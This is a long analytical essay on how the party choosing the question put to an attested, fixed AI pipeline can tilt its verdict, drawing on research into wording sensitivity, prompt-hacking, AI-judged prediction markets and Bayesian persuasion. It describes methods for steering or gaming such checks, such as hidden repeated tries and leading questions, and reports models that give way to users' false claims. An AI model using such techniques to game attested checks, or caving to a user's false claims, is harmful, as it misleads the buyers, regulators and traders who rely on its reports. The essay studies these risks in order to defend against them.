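# How the choice of question shapes what a fixed, attested AI system reports

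## What attestation proves and what the choice of question leaves open

An attestation is cryptographic evidence that a particular AI model, running unaltered, produced a particular output. It lets people rely on a computer that somebody else controls. Researchers have proposed it for safety tests of AI models, for scoring grant applications, and for AI agents whose makers advertise a safety filter. In each case, somebody also chooses what to ask the model, and the attestation does not show why they chose it.

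Suppose a company wants to convince buyers that its space heater is safe. An independent body has loaded the heater's test reports into an attested AI system. The company asks the system "Is this heater safe?", gets the answer "Yes", and publishes the signed answer. Any buyer can check the signature to confirm that the company could not have swapped in a model that gives more favorable answers, added an instruction to answer favorably, or edited the reply. But the company chose the question, and it may have tried other questions first.

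The company here is the *sender*, the party that asks the AI system a question, reports its answer and wants a particular conclusion believed. The *receiver* is whoever acts on the reported answer, such as a buyer, a regulator, or a prediction market that pays out on an AI system's verdict. The AI system is a *fixed pipeline*, meaning that the sender can choose the question but cannot change the model, its settings, its documents or its system prompt (the standing instructions that the operator places ahead of every question). The issue is how much control the sender has over the conclusion by choosing the question.

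### How an attestation works

Attestation starts with a trusted execution environment, or enclave, which is an isolated area of a processor. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), no other software on the machine can read the enclave's memory, not even the core of the operating system, and debugging tools do not work inside it. Large models run mostly on separate accelerator chips, so designers have to extend the isolated area to those chips.

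When the enclave starts, the hardware measures what it loads by computing a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character does. Anyone with the same files can recompute it. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a system for a funding agency in which the measurement covers the program, the model's weights, the scoring rubric and the prompt template. The agency publishes the expected fingerprints in advance, so a different model or rubric produces a visible mismatch.

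The chip then signs the measurement with a secret key, and the chip's manufacturer vouches for that key. A verifier checks that the signature traces back to the manufacturer, that the measurement matches the published one, and that the statement contains a random number the verifier has just supplied. This number, called a nonce, prevents an operator from replaying an old statement.

The signed statement described so far covers the machine but no particular answer. To cover an answer, the program inside the enclave hashes the input and output together and includes the result in the statement. *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) writes this as *d* = Hash(*x*, *r*), where *x* is the input and *r* the response. A reader who has both can recompute *d* and compare it with the signed value. When the researchers tampered with their own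 system, the checks caught all 100 altered responses, all 100 altered attestation files and all 10 altered copies of the program. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) comes close to covering a complete fixed pipeline. Its signed proof ties together the model, inputs, system prompt, output and the verifier's nonce.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, built a working prototype for safety testing. An enclave runs an auditor's test code and test questions against a model and publishes a signed score. When a user later prompts that model, the reply comes with an attestation linking the model's hash, the prompt, the reply and the audit score. The prototype ran a compressed 8-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary processors inside Amazon's enclaves. It cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens (word fragments), against $0.12 for the uncompressed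 model on a graphics chip without an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues expect the overhead to fall to perhaps fivefold on graphics chips that support enclaves. Everyone involved still has to trust the hardware vendor.

Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tested the binding step alone. The set-up hashed the recorded outcome of an AI agent's action, combined the hash with a fresh nonce, and had a security chip sign the result together with a measurement standing in for the model. The check returned "Attested" for a valid, fresh statement, "Contested" when the model's measurement had been changed, and "Expired" when an old statement was replayed. A forged outcome attached to a genuine signature failed the check. The security chip was emulated in software and the agent's record was synthetic, so the experiment shows that the protocol works as designed, but not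 that real hardware would withstand an attacker.

Sokolov also notes that language models often choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different runs. This matters a good deal for the heater, because the signature then proves only that the system gave this answer once, not that the model would always give it. A third party cannot check by rerunning the model unless the attestation also fixes the state of the random-number generator and the exact numerical set-up.

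Commercial services do not yet offer the whole chain. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) reviews Amazon, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google and rates inference inside an enclave as "near-term", or roughly two to three years from deployment. It places certificates that bind each output to its input and model, which none of the four companies sells, in a slower category of five to ten years.

### Three levels of disclosure

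Even a perfect certificate of this kind, covering the exact wording of the question, is no evidence of why the sender chose that question or what else the sender asked. Bicakci lists a sound model, a valid rubric, unbiased training data, uncompromised hardware, and documents free of hidden instructions as things attestation cannot guarantee. The list omits the choice of question, which makes sense for grant scoring, where the agency writes the rubric and an applicant supplies only a proposal. *AI Identity* (2026) comes closer to the issue, noting that an enclave will run whatever code it receives and that neither attestation nor an audit log can verify that an AI agent's intent was legitimate. Nor can they verify the intent of the person typing the question.

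*Attestable Audits* largely avoids the problem in its testing step, because the auditor and the regulator agree on the test questions and the company under test does not write them. The heater company can choose its own questions, and two features of the design would help it. Each user session runs in a fresh enclave with its memory wiped, which protects privacy but leaves the enclave with no record or count of earlier questions. The user also decides whether to show an attestation to anyone. Nonces alone do not prevent selective reporting, because unless something limits the number of runs per nonce, a sender can make several runs under the same one and pass on the best result.

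What the receiver gets to see then falls under one of three headings.

- *Question hidden.* The company publishes "Yes, it is safe" and a valid signature, without the question. The scheme of Jin and colleagues permits this, since the program can sign Hash(*r*) alone where nobody requires it to bind the input.
- *Question shown, other tries hidden.* The company publishes the question and the answer, both covered by the signature, and keeps quiet about eleven other questions whose answers it liked less. Those eleven are *hidden tries*.
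- *Question and all tries shown.* The receiver sees everything the company asked, including repeats of the same question. This takes a record that the company cannot prune, such as the append-only log that Bicakci proposes for grant scores, in which any deletion is detectable.

Hiding the question is not automatically the best policy for the sender, since a wary receiver may draw conclusions from its absence.

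### Why a steady model can still be steerable

*Wording sensitivity* is how much a model's answers vary when the same question is worded differently. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) reviews several published measures of it, most of which compare a model's responses to equivalent prompts. *Steerability* is how far a sender who picks the wording can push the answer in a chosen direction. Sensitivity is usually an average over wordings, whereas steerability depends on the most favourable wording the sender can find.

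Suppose there are twenty ways to word the question about the heater, and the model answers "unsafe" to nineteen of them and "safe" to one. Two different wordings picked at random will get conflicting answers only one time in ten, so the model looks fairly steady. But a sender who wants the answer "safe" and can test all twenty wordings is certain to find the one that produces it.

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) defines a closely related pair of quantities for studies in which social scientists have a language model label texts and then run statistical tests on the labels. The *risk* is the probability that a set-up drawn at random from the reasonable ways to set up the model leads to a wrong conclusion. Manipulation is *feasible* if at least one reasonable set-up leads to the particular wrong conclusion somebody wants. The choice of prompt contributed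 less than 1% of the explained variance in risk, yet for 94.4% of hypotheses with no true effect, some set-up produced a false positive. The set-ups also ranged over 18 models, which a fixed pipeline rules out, so the same prompts with any one model could have produced false positives for at most 94.4% of those hypotheses.

Averages can also hide changes by pooling different questions. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) placed long strings of meaningless pseudo-words before benchmark questions. The overall accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 changed by no more than 0.9 percentage points on any of four benchmarks. Accuracy on individual questions changed more, but it rose on some and fell on others, so the changes mostly cancelled out. Across the eight models in the study, the average size of the change per question reached 13.6 points in the worst case, and accuracy on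 the hardest-hit tenth of questions fell by as much as 53.2 points. GPT-5.5 was much steadier, with maximums of 4.9 and 12.2 points. The study added irrelevant text rather than rewording the questions, so its figures do not apply to the heater, but changes in opposite directions can cancel out in an average there too.

True paraphrases show a similar pattern. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, found that average accuracy typically shifted by 0 to 5 points, while up to 23% of questions received a different grade. They distinguish the share of questions that a model gets right on at least one wording from the share it gets right on every wording. The second share matters more for a yes/no question like the heater's, because a sender who wants the wrong answer needs only one wording on which the model fails.

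However, a model's sensitivity to wording does not by itself give a sender control over its answer. A sender with one attempt has to know in advance which way a wording will push the answer. In the padding experiments, Zhang and colleagues could partly predict from a model's uncertainty how much its accuracy on a question would change, but not whether it would rise or fall, and the changes in one model had essentially no correlation with those in another. If wording had similar effects, a sender who had not tested it, or had tested it only on a different model, would be guessing. A sender who can try wordings on the pipeline itself does not need to predict their effects, which is why hidden tries matter so much.

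Repeating the published question does little to show how the choice of question affected the answer. *When Stability Fails* (2026) reports on models asked to pick out important genes from a fixed dataset. Each prompt gave highly stable lists when repeated, but two similar prompts gave different lists from the same data. A receiver who only reran the sender's prompt would have seen stable results and missed their dependence on the wording.

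For a deliberate push in one direction there is a more direct measure. Miehling, Desmond and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Prompt Steerability of Large Language Models*, gave models statements of principle to follow, such as "It's important to do a thorough job in your work", and then asked yes/no questions about the same trait. Their index for a push towards the positive extreme is

γ⁺ = [W(base, all positive) − W(steered, all positive)] / W(all positive, all negative)

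where W is the Wasserstein distance between two distributions of behaviour, roughly the effort of reshaping one into the other. "Base" is the model's behaviour without steering, and "all positive" and "all negative" are what it would look like if every answer went one way. The index runs from −1 to 1, and it can be negative because a push may backfire. Many of the models they tested had limited steerability, and some traits were easier to push one way than the other. Miehling and colleagues put their statements in the system prompt, which a fixed pipeline locks, so the heater company would have to work similar text into the question.

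### The kinds of cue

Kim, Bean and colleagues (2026), in *FramingQA*, define the framing effect as a change in a model's responses when the question is framed differently but the evidence, and the fact it determines, stay the same. The idea comes from the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who showed that people reverse their preferences between logically equivalent options when the description changes. Kim and colleagues distinguish the effect from sycophancy, in which a model goes along with an opinion the user has expressed. They point out that a yes/no question has no neutral form, because it has to name one of the two answers. The heater company therefore cannot avoid framing its question, even if it wants to be fair.

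These are the main cues a sender can use, applied to the heater:

| Cue | Example | Does the correct answer stay the same? |
|---|---|---|
| Polarity | "Is it safe?" or "Is it unsafe?" | Each correct answer determines the other |
| Option order | "Safe or unsafe?" or "Unsafe or safe?" | Yes |
| Gain or loss wording | "990 of 1,000 units passed. Is it safe?" or "10 of 1,000 units failed. Is it safe?" | Yes |
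| Presupposition | "Why is it safer than its rivals?" | The facts do, but a correct reply has to test the premise first |
| Stated belief | "I'm sure it is safe. Is it?" | Yes, unless the belief is itself evidence |
| Persona | "You are an engineer at the company. Is it safe?" | On the facts, yes, though a role can imply a different standard of safety |

Some reported sensitivity to cues may not be real. *Spurious Prompts* (2026) cites work arguing that rigid scoring, which rejects a right answer in an unexpected format, can inflate the measured sensitivity.

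The right-hand column matters because a changed answer is not always the model's mistake. Two questions are *equivalent wordings* if they have the same correct answer, or if the correct answer to either one determines the correct answer to the other. A model that answers "yes" to both "Is it safe?" and "Is it unsafe?" has made a mistake. But "Is it safe if used exactly as the manual directs?" is a different question, and a model can correctly answer "yes" to it and "no" to "Is it safe?" In that case, the company benefits from asking the narrower question, even though the answer is true.

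Researchers try to ensure that changing a prompt's wording doesn't change the correct answer. Faghih and colleagues used one model to check that each paraphrase requested exactly the same information and a second to check that the original and the paraphrase implied each other. Human annotators then reviewed about 1,250 pairs and agreed in 92 to 98% of cases. Kim and colleagues use premises that only point to something already in the text, such as a customer's unhappiness with a shop that has closed, so the model gets no new information and the correct answer stays the same. It can still be hard to tell whether two prompts ask for the same thing. In the gene study, the two prompts differed slightly in emphasis, so part of the difference in results may have been a reasonable response to different instructions.

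Suppose instead that the company writes "An outside laboratory found no faults last month. Is the heater safe?" and the laboratory's report is not among the documents. A model may reasonably give the first sentence some weight, and if that sentence is false, the answer will be a sensible response to a false statement. The signature would show that the sentence was part of the input, but not whether it was true. A receiver who can read the question can at least ask the laboratory.

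## Three views of how much control the question leaves

People disagree about how much the heater company gains by choosing its own question. One view is that whoever picks the question can largely pick the conclusion. Another is that capable models give much the same answer however they are asked, and that careless scoring accounts for much of the sensitivity researchers have measured. A third is that the question does influence the answer, but people can allow for this if they see the question before they rely on the answer. These views come from debates about scientific research, benchmark scores and betting markets, so some of the arguments change when the model is a fixed pipeline.

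### Whoever picks the question can largely pick the conclusion

Kosch and Feger (2025), in *Prompt-Hacking*, argue by analogy with p-hacking, a well-known malpractice in statistics in which a researcher tries analyses until one gives a significant result, then reports that one. The researcher might leave out a variable, collect more data, or change the hypothesis after seeing the result. Researchers conventionally call a result significant if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 5% of the time. Someone who runs twenty independent analyses on data with no real effect should therefore expect about one to come out significant.

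Prompt-hacking means rewording the instructions to a language model until its output supports the conclusion the researcher wants. Kosch and Feger also coin the term PARKing, for "Prompt Adjustments to Reach Known Outcomes", by analogy with HARKing (hypothesizing after the results are known). In HARKing, a researcher rewrites the hypothesis to fit the data, while in PARKing the researcher keeps the hypothesis and changes the prompt until the model's output about the data fits it.

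Kosch and Feger expect this to be easy, because the number of possible prompts is unlimited and a slight change in phrasing can change the output. They think researchers may do it unintentionally, which is plausible, since some rewording is normally needed to get usable output. They also cite Meredith Ringel Morris, who had criticized researchers for not reporting how many prompts failed before one succeeded.

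They consider prompt-hacking worse than p-hacking for two reasons. First, statistical tests are neutral tools that people misuse, whereas language models pick up biases from their training data, so even using them correctly cannot guarantee a valid result. Second, other researchers can uncover p-hacking by redoing the analysis, but a language model may give a different output when they rerun it.

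Kosch and Feger advise researchers to ask first whether they need a language model at all, and to use an established method if one will do the job. Those who go ahead should preregister their prompts (publish them before running the analysis), record every version, report any departure from the plan, and repeat prompts to check whether the answers are stable. Kosch and Feger also want research archives such as Zenodo to store preregistered prompts with the exact model versions. But they think these steps give only partial protection, and for most data analysis they recommend "just don't do it".

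This is an opinion paper with no experiment, so it gives a reason to expect prompt-hacking but does not measure how well it works. Attestation also weakens both reasons for thinking prompt-hacking is worse than p-hacking. A signed answer establishes what the model output on that occasion, even if another run would differ. A bias that the sender cannot change does not by itself give the sender control. If the model in the heater example gives laboratory reports too much weight, it will do so for honest and dishonest companies alike. The bias helps the company only if the company can find a question that triggers it.

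All the company can still do is search through possible questions. This is much like trying many statistical analyses and reporting one, because the receiver sees a single result and does not know how many attempts came before it. But a statistician knows roughly how often an analysis will come out significant when there is no real effect, because the 5% threshold sets that rate, while nobody knows in advance what share of wordings will change a given model's answer. If that share is zero, the company gains nothing by trying a thousand questions.

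### Capable models answer much the same however one asks

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that the wording of a question affects a model's answers less than researchers had thought. Earlier work had found large effects from trivial changes. On one science test, relabelling the answer options from letters to numbers completely reversed the ranking of four open models. Hua and colleagues suspected that the scoring methods were responsible. If the reference answer is "50 years" and a model writes "Fifty years", a scorer that counts matching words gives it half marks. For multiple-choice tests, a common method ignores the model's written reply and compares the probabilities it assigns to the options, which can produce wrong scores when the prompt asks for the answer in another format.

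They tested four small open models, plus GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash. Each model answered questions from six benchmarks under 12 prompt templates, which GPT-4o helped paraphrase. They scored the answers by the conventional method, where one existed, and also with a language model as judge. The judge saw the question, the correct answer and the model's response, and decided whether the two answers meant the same thing.

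The difference was sometimes very large. Under conventional scoring, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 on a school science test ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the template, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, the standard deviation was half a point. (Hua and colleagues also report a range of 17 points with the judge, which must be a mistake, because twelve scores that far apart would have a standard deviation of at least 3 points.) The ranking of the four open models also became steadier, with the average correlation between rankings under different templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means identical rankings. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, it rose only from 0.15 to 0.50 for the same four models.

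The mathematics benchmark provides some evidence that the low sensitivity found with the judge is not simply due to lenient marking that hides real differences. The benchmark's conventional scorer checks whether two expressions are mathematically equivalent, and sensitivity was about as low with that scorer as with the judge. Hua and colleagues also had three students mark 3,600 answers by hand, covering 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The table gives the share of questions on which all 12 answers were right or all 12 were wrong.

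| Benchmark | Subject | Model | All 12 templates agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Short factual questions | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% |
| ARC-Challenge | School science | Gemma-2 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | Elementary science | Gemma-2 | 80% |
| MATH | Competition mathematics | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% |
| NarrativeQA | Questions about stories | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | Gemma-2 | 52% |

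Hua and colleagues read the overall figure of 73% as a sign that templates have minimal impact. That seems right for comparing models on a benchmark, but a sender would be more interested in the other 27%, the 80 of 300 questions on which at least one ordinary template turned a right answer into a wrong one or the reverse. Some of that will be noise in the marking, especially for the stories, where the students agreed with each other least. The mathematics templates also varied the worked examples in the prompt, not just the wording. Still, a sender with twelve ordinary templates to choose from could have chosen between a right and a wrong answer on a fair number of questions, mostly the harder ones. On a multiple-choice test, the wrong answer might not be the one the sender wanted, but this problem doesn't arise with yes/no questions, which have only one wrong answer.

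The templates were also neutral, with instructions such as "Select the correct answer based on your understanding", and none hinted at an answer or stated a belief. The study therefore measures sensitivity to wording and provides little evidence about what a deliberately slanted question can do.

The part of the argument about scoring applies well to the heater. A buyer who reads the published answer will understand it whatever its format, so the artifact Hua and colleagues identified mostly disappears. It could come back if a program had to read the answer, for example to release a payment only when the output is exactly "YES".

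This study supports the part about capable models less than one might expect. Hua and colleagues also tested two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and the first Mistral-7B-Instruct. Using a judge cut the standard deviation from 14.1 points to 1.8 for Llama-2, and from 3.9 to 1.0 for Mistral. They conclude that the older models never had much of the problem, so newer models did not fix it.

A separate argument for the same view is that evidence about particular models goes out of date quickly, so reports of easily swayed models may describe systems that few people still use. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras (2026) found 18,574 academic papers that evaluate language models and compared the models they tested with the best one publicly available at the time, using an index of general capability from the research group Epoch AI. The median paper's models were 10.45 points behind. Among the 746 papers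 that stated their test date and used a model with an index score, the median gap was 3.52 points.

Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, examined 40 publications from the year to July 2026. The newest model in each was a median of 281 days old when the work appeared, and 35 of the 40 included a model family that already had a public successor. Only three had clearly rerun any of their tests on a successor. Iacono chose the 40 for variety, so the figures do not describe the whole field. They do fit the complaint in Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026) that slow publication leaves findings partly outdated.

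This argument applies equally to reassuring results. The newest model in the study by Hua and colleagues dates from April 2025. Iacono also warns against assuming that everything ages at the same rate, and lists prompt effects among the patterns that may persist even when a model's scores change. A fixed pipeline does not improve with the rest of the field. Once an independent body locks a model into the heater system, the company can keep exploiting any weakness it finds until somebody replaces the model.

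### The question's influence can be exposed and priced

A prediction market lets people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and someone then has to decide whether it did. In January 2026, Andrew Hall, a political economist at Stanford, proposed that a language model should make that decision. a16z crypto, the cryptocurrency arm of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, published his essay, *How AI judges can scale prediction markets*. Hall works with the firm's research lab and advises technology companies, startups and blockchain protocols. The firm states that the views are not its own, but it invests in crypto companies and would stand to gain if the idea caught on.

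Hall starts from disputes that existing methods handled badly. More than $6 million had been traded on Venezuela's presidential election when the government declared Nicolás Maduro the winner and international observers alleged fraud. Another contract depended on an online map of territorial control in Ukraine, which somebody allegedly edited to change the outcome. In a market worth over $200 million on whether Ukraine's president would wear a suit, the first ruling was "Yes", but it became "No" after holders of UMA, a digital token whose owners can vote on disputed contracts, challenged it. Hall objects that large holders can vote on contracts they have bet on.

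Under the proposal, whoever creates a contract names an exact model version and writes the exact prompt that will decide the outcome. A cryptographic commitment on a blockchain (a shared public ledger that nobody can secretly alter) fixes both. Traders can read the prompt, see which information sources the model will use, and stay away if they object. The model later runs with that prompt, and its output determines who gets paid. Hall argues that this is harder to manipulate than a web page or a committee, and more neutral because the model has no money at stake.

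Hall concedes four objections:

- The model will make mistakes, such as misreading an article or inventing a fact.
- If the prompt names particular news sources, somebody may plant a story in one of them. Hall recommends using several independent sources.
- An attacker might corrupt the model's training data. Hall thinks this possible but expensive, and uncertain to pay off, because the attacker would have to act long before the contract existed.
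- If every market uses a different model and prompt, trading splits into small pools and prices become hard to compare. Hall hopes that people will experiment and then settle on tested defaults.

The reply to the first objection is the core of the third view: "The model doesn't have to be perfect; it has to be predictable." If traders know how a model tends to rule in doubtful cases, they can include that in the price.

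A small calculation shows how this would work. Suppose a contract pays $1 if the model rules "yes". Let *p* be the probability that the event happens, *a* the probability of a "yes" ruling if it does, and *b* the probability of a "yes" ruling if it does not. The fair price in dollars is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*

With *p* = 0.6, *a* = 0.95 and *b* = 0.2, the price is 65 cents. A trader who knows *a* and *b* can calculate from this price that the event has a 60% chance. The market still functions even though the model wrongly rules "yes" a fifth of the time when the event has not happened.

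The calculation also shows two drawbacks. Anyone who reads the 65-cent price as a 65% chance will be wrong. Hall makes the same complaint about today's markets, where prices mix the probability of the event with guesses about how the dispute process will rule. A predictable judge solves this problem only for people who know how it tends to rule.

The other harm is to traders who know less than the contract's creator. The creator could try several prompts on invented news stories, choose one that leans towards "yes", and tell nobody that it does. If other traders assume that *b* is 0.05, they will value the contract at 59 cents when it is worth 65, and the creator can buy it at the lower price. None of Hall's four objections covers this case. The creator can profit even if the prompt is public, as long as they have tested it more thoroughly than anyone else.

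David Christopher raised a different problem the following week, in Bankless' *The Missing Layer in AI-Resolved Prediction Markets*. A trader who lost money could rerun the prompt and get the opposite ruling, because graphics chips do many calculations at once and tiny differences in their order add up. Christopher suggests using a system from EigenAI that requires identical chips and uses special mathematical software to keep the order of calculation the same. EigenAI reports that all 10,000 test runs matched exactly.

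With attestation, the market could instead agree in advance that the first signed run is final. That would settle who gets paid, although luck would decide some close cases and the market would have to prevent extra runs. Neither remedy makes a model predictable in the sense Hall needs, because repeatable answers can still depend on small details of the wording, as in the gene study.

### Where the views part

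Some of the disagreement is only apparent, because Kosch and Feger worry about steerability while Hua and colleagues mostly measured wording sensitivity, and both could be right about the same model. They do disagree about how much a single rewording matters. Kosch and Feger write that outputs vary dramatically with phrasing, which is hard to reconcile with a standard deviation of half a point. Slanted questions may change outputs more than neutral templates do. Kim and colleagues tested slanted questions on nine open models with up to 70 billion parameters and found that high accuracy on each version of a question did not guarantee robustness across versions.

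It is also unclear whether the effect shrinks as models become more capable. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave 45 models 20 choices between two defensible options, such as what to name a cat. Each model saw a neutral question and a leading version, such as "Luna is the better choice, right?" The leading version changed the rate of agreement by between +32 and −32 percentage points. It tended to make older models agree more and newer ones agree less. Between early and recent releases, the effect went from +4 to −28 points in the GPT family, from +7 to −32 in Claude, and from +16 to −11 in Qwen.

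Parikh correctly describes this as growing resistance to bids for agreement, but for a sender, the effect in GPT and Claude became larger and changed direction. If a newer model reacted the same way to a question about safety, the heater company could ask "The heater is unsafe, right?" and hope for a "no". Ending the question with "maybe?" instead of "right?" raised agreement above the neutral version in all 45 models, by 19.6 points on average. Parikh notes that "maybe" also weakens the claim, so agreeing with it more often may be partly reasonable. The questions were also about matters of taste, and the models ran with reasoning switched off where possible, so the effects could be much smaller for a factual question put to a model that reasons first.

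A question may change the substance of an answer or only its tone. Suppose the heater's test reports imply that 1% of units fail. A model might give that figure however the company asks, yet call the heater "safe" in reply to one question and "not fully safe" in reply to another. A buyer could then avoid the problem by asking for the number, but that would not help if the choice of question changed the model's estimate.

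Another of Parikh's tests, which bears on this indirectly, put models under pressure over four turns of conversation. In one example, a user insisted that 5 × 9 = 54 and became contemptuous. The oldest third of the 38 models gave way 43% of the time, and models released since mid-2025 still gave way 23% of the time. Anthropic's models were more likely than others to name the user's feelings and offer an alternative, and Google's were more likely to cite their own rules.

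The views differ more sharply about repeated tries, because the value of trying again depends on rare wordings that don't show up in an average. Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026), in *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, argue that waiting for better models offers little protection, since one workable set-up is enough to produce a false result. In four of the six newer models they tested, at least one of eleven set-ups still produced the false result they were looking for. Baumann and colleagues' work on LLM hacking uses the same reasoning.

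Finally, the views differ on whether showing the question or committing to it in advance is enough. Hall's proposal relies on both, while Kosch and Feger treat preregistration as a partial remedy. How much an advance commitment helps depends on whether the evidence already exists. When somebody creates a prediction market, the news that will decide it does not yet exist, so the creator can test prompts only on imitations. But the heater's test reports already exist, so the company could put twenty questions to the system in private, pick the one with the best answer, and only then publicly commit to that question.

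Showing the question has a different weakness. It helps only people who can judge the question. Traders with money at stake may test a prompt themselves. Someone buying a heater will probably read "Is it safe if used exactly as the manual directs?", see the signed "Yes", and not wonder why the company added the condition.

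## What the sender gains when the question is shown and when it is hidden

Choosing the question can help the heater company even if every buyer understands exactly how the wording tilts the answer. Economists have studied this kind of influence by prosecutors, salespeople and lobbyists. They have modeled how much a sender gains when the receiver sees the question and when the receiver does not.

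### Treating a question as a test

Two numbers are enough to describe a yes/no question, as with the AI judge of a prediction market. They are the probability that the system answers "safe" when the heater is safe (*a*) and the probability that it answers "safe" when the heater is unsafe (*b*). A perfect question would have *a* = 1 and *b* = 0. A leading question, if it works as intended, raises both numbers because it pushes the answer towards "safe" whatever the documents show.

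It may seem odd to speak of probabilities when the model and the documents are fixed. Some of the randomness comes from the way language models pick their words, but most of it is ignorance. Nobody knows in advance what the pipeline will make of this heater's test reports, so *a* and *b* stand for how often it would answer "safe" across many heaters of each kind. The simplest version of the theory also assumes that the company knows no more about the heater than the buyers do, and that it asks only once. (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei (2026) and Arieli and Stewart (2025), in *Bayesian Persuasion without Commitment*, work out when private extra tries lower the sender's payoff and when they don't.)

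Suppose buyers start out 30% confident that the heater is safe, and approve it if their confidence reaches 50%. If they update correctly, by Bayes' rule, their confidence after the answer "safe" is

*pa* / [*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*]

where *p* is their starting confidence. The bottom of the fraction is the overall chance of getting the answer "safe".

The company can choose between a neutral question, a leading one such as "The heater is safe, isn't it?", and a heavily leading one that praises the heater first. The values of *a* and *b* I give each question below are illustrative. Experiments are needed to measure how far real questions tilt real models.

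### When buyers see the question

The central result comes from *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which uses the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. Both are at first 30% confident that the defendant is guilty, and the judge will convict if the judge's confidence reaches 50%. The prosecutor chooses how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order or what to ask an expert witness, and must by law report the outcome in full.

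An investigation that always uncovered the truth would lead to conviction 30% of the time. The prosecutor does better with one that points to guilt for every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. A defendant it points to is then exactly 50% likely to be guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. The judge therefore convicts 60% of the time, even though the judge knows that 70% of defendants are innocent and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

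If the judge updates correctly, their average confidence in guilt after the investigation, taken over everything it might find, must equal their confidence beforehand. This limits how often the prosecutor can win a conviction. Here, 60% of cases leave the judge 50% confident and 40% leave the judge at 0%, which averages to 30%. The same rule limits approvals of the heater. If buyers approve only when they are at least 50% confident, and their average confidence must be 30%, they can approve at most 0.3 / 0.5 = 60% of the time. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that no other way of communicating with a rational receiver can give the sender more.

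To reach 60%, the company would need a question with *a* = 1 and *b* = 3/7. A prosecutor with complete freedom can design such a test, but a company with a fixed pipeline can choose only among the pairs of numbers that its questions produce.

| Question | *a* | *b* | Chance of "safe" | Confidence after "safe" | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.90 | 0.10 | 34.0% | 79.4% | 34.0% |
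| Leading | 0.98 | 0.35 | 53.9% | 54.5% | 53.9% |
| Heavily leading | 0.99 | 0.60 | 71.7% | 41.4% | 0% |
| Ideal for an unrestricted sender | 1.00 | 0.43 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 60.0% |

The heavily leading question produces the most "safe" answers but no approvals, because buyers who can see the question discount the answer too much. The company therefore asks the leading question instead and gets approval 53.9% of the time, close to the cap.

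With a 50% threshold, the answer "safe" persuades buyers only if *a*/*b* is at least (1 − *p*)/*p*, where *p* is their starting confidence. At a starting confidence of 30%, the required ratio is about 2.33. The neutral question has a ratio of 9, the leading one 2.8 and the heavily leading one 1.65, so only the first two work. More sceptical buyers can force the company to ask a fairer question. At a starting confidence of 25%, the required ratio rises to 3, so the leading question stops working and the company has to ask the neutral one. At 40%, the required ratio drops to 1.5, and even the heavily leading question works. Above 50%, buyers approve without being told anything, so the company would rather not ask.

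Buyers who ignored the pipeline and rejected every heater would be right 70% of the time. The neutral question raises that to 90%, while the leading question raises it only to 74.9%. With the question that is best for an unrestricted sender, it stays at 70%, so the buyers gain nothing from the test and the company gets all of the benefit.

All this assumes that the company cannot hide an unwelcome answer. Kamenica and Gentzkow show that letting the sender stay silent does not change the possible outcomes, provided that the receiver knows which test the sender chose and the sender cannot forge a result. Buyers who know that the company asked the leading question, and then hear nothing, will conclude that the answer was "unsafe".

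### When the question is hidden

Arieli and Stewart split the usual commitment assumption into separate parts: the receiver knows which test the sender chose, the sender discloses everything, and nobody can fake the results. An attestation that covers only the answer ensures only that the results aren't faked.

When the question is hidden, the outcome depends on what buyers assume it was. If they assume it was neutral, a signed "safe" makes them 79.4% confident and they approve. The company can then ask the heavily leading question and get approval 71.7% of the time. This is above the 60% cap because the cap applies only to buyers who update correctly, and these buyers are wrong about which question was asked. Their confidence should be 41.4%. They make the right decision only 57.7% of the time, so they would do better to ignore the pipeline.

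More careful buyers consider which question the company would ask. If a "safe" answer to a hidden question persuaded them even some of the time, the company would ask the heavily leading question, because it produces "safe" most often. A "safe" answer to that question doesn't justify approval, so these buyers never approve. The company might sincerely promise to ask only the neutral question, but buyers would have no reason to believe it. A certificate that covered the question would raise the company's approval rate from 0% to 53.9%.

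*Covert learning and disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) derives a general version of this result. In the main example, a sender wants to convince a receiver who starts out 25% confident, and earns 1 if that confidence reaches 40% and 3 if it reaches 80%. With a public test, the sender chooses one that leaves the receiver at either 0% or 80%, for an average payoff of about 0.94. If the test were secret, the sender would be tempted to loosen it a little to get good news more often. The receiver therefore gives every claim the least favourable reading that the proof allows. If the sender can prove only that confidence should be at least 50%, the receiver settles on exactly 50%, and the average payoff falls to 0.50. Adding a way to prove "at least 90%" raises it to about 0.83, so in this sense being able to prove more works like being able to commit.

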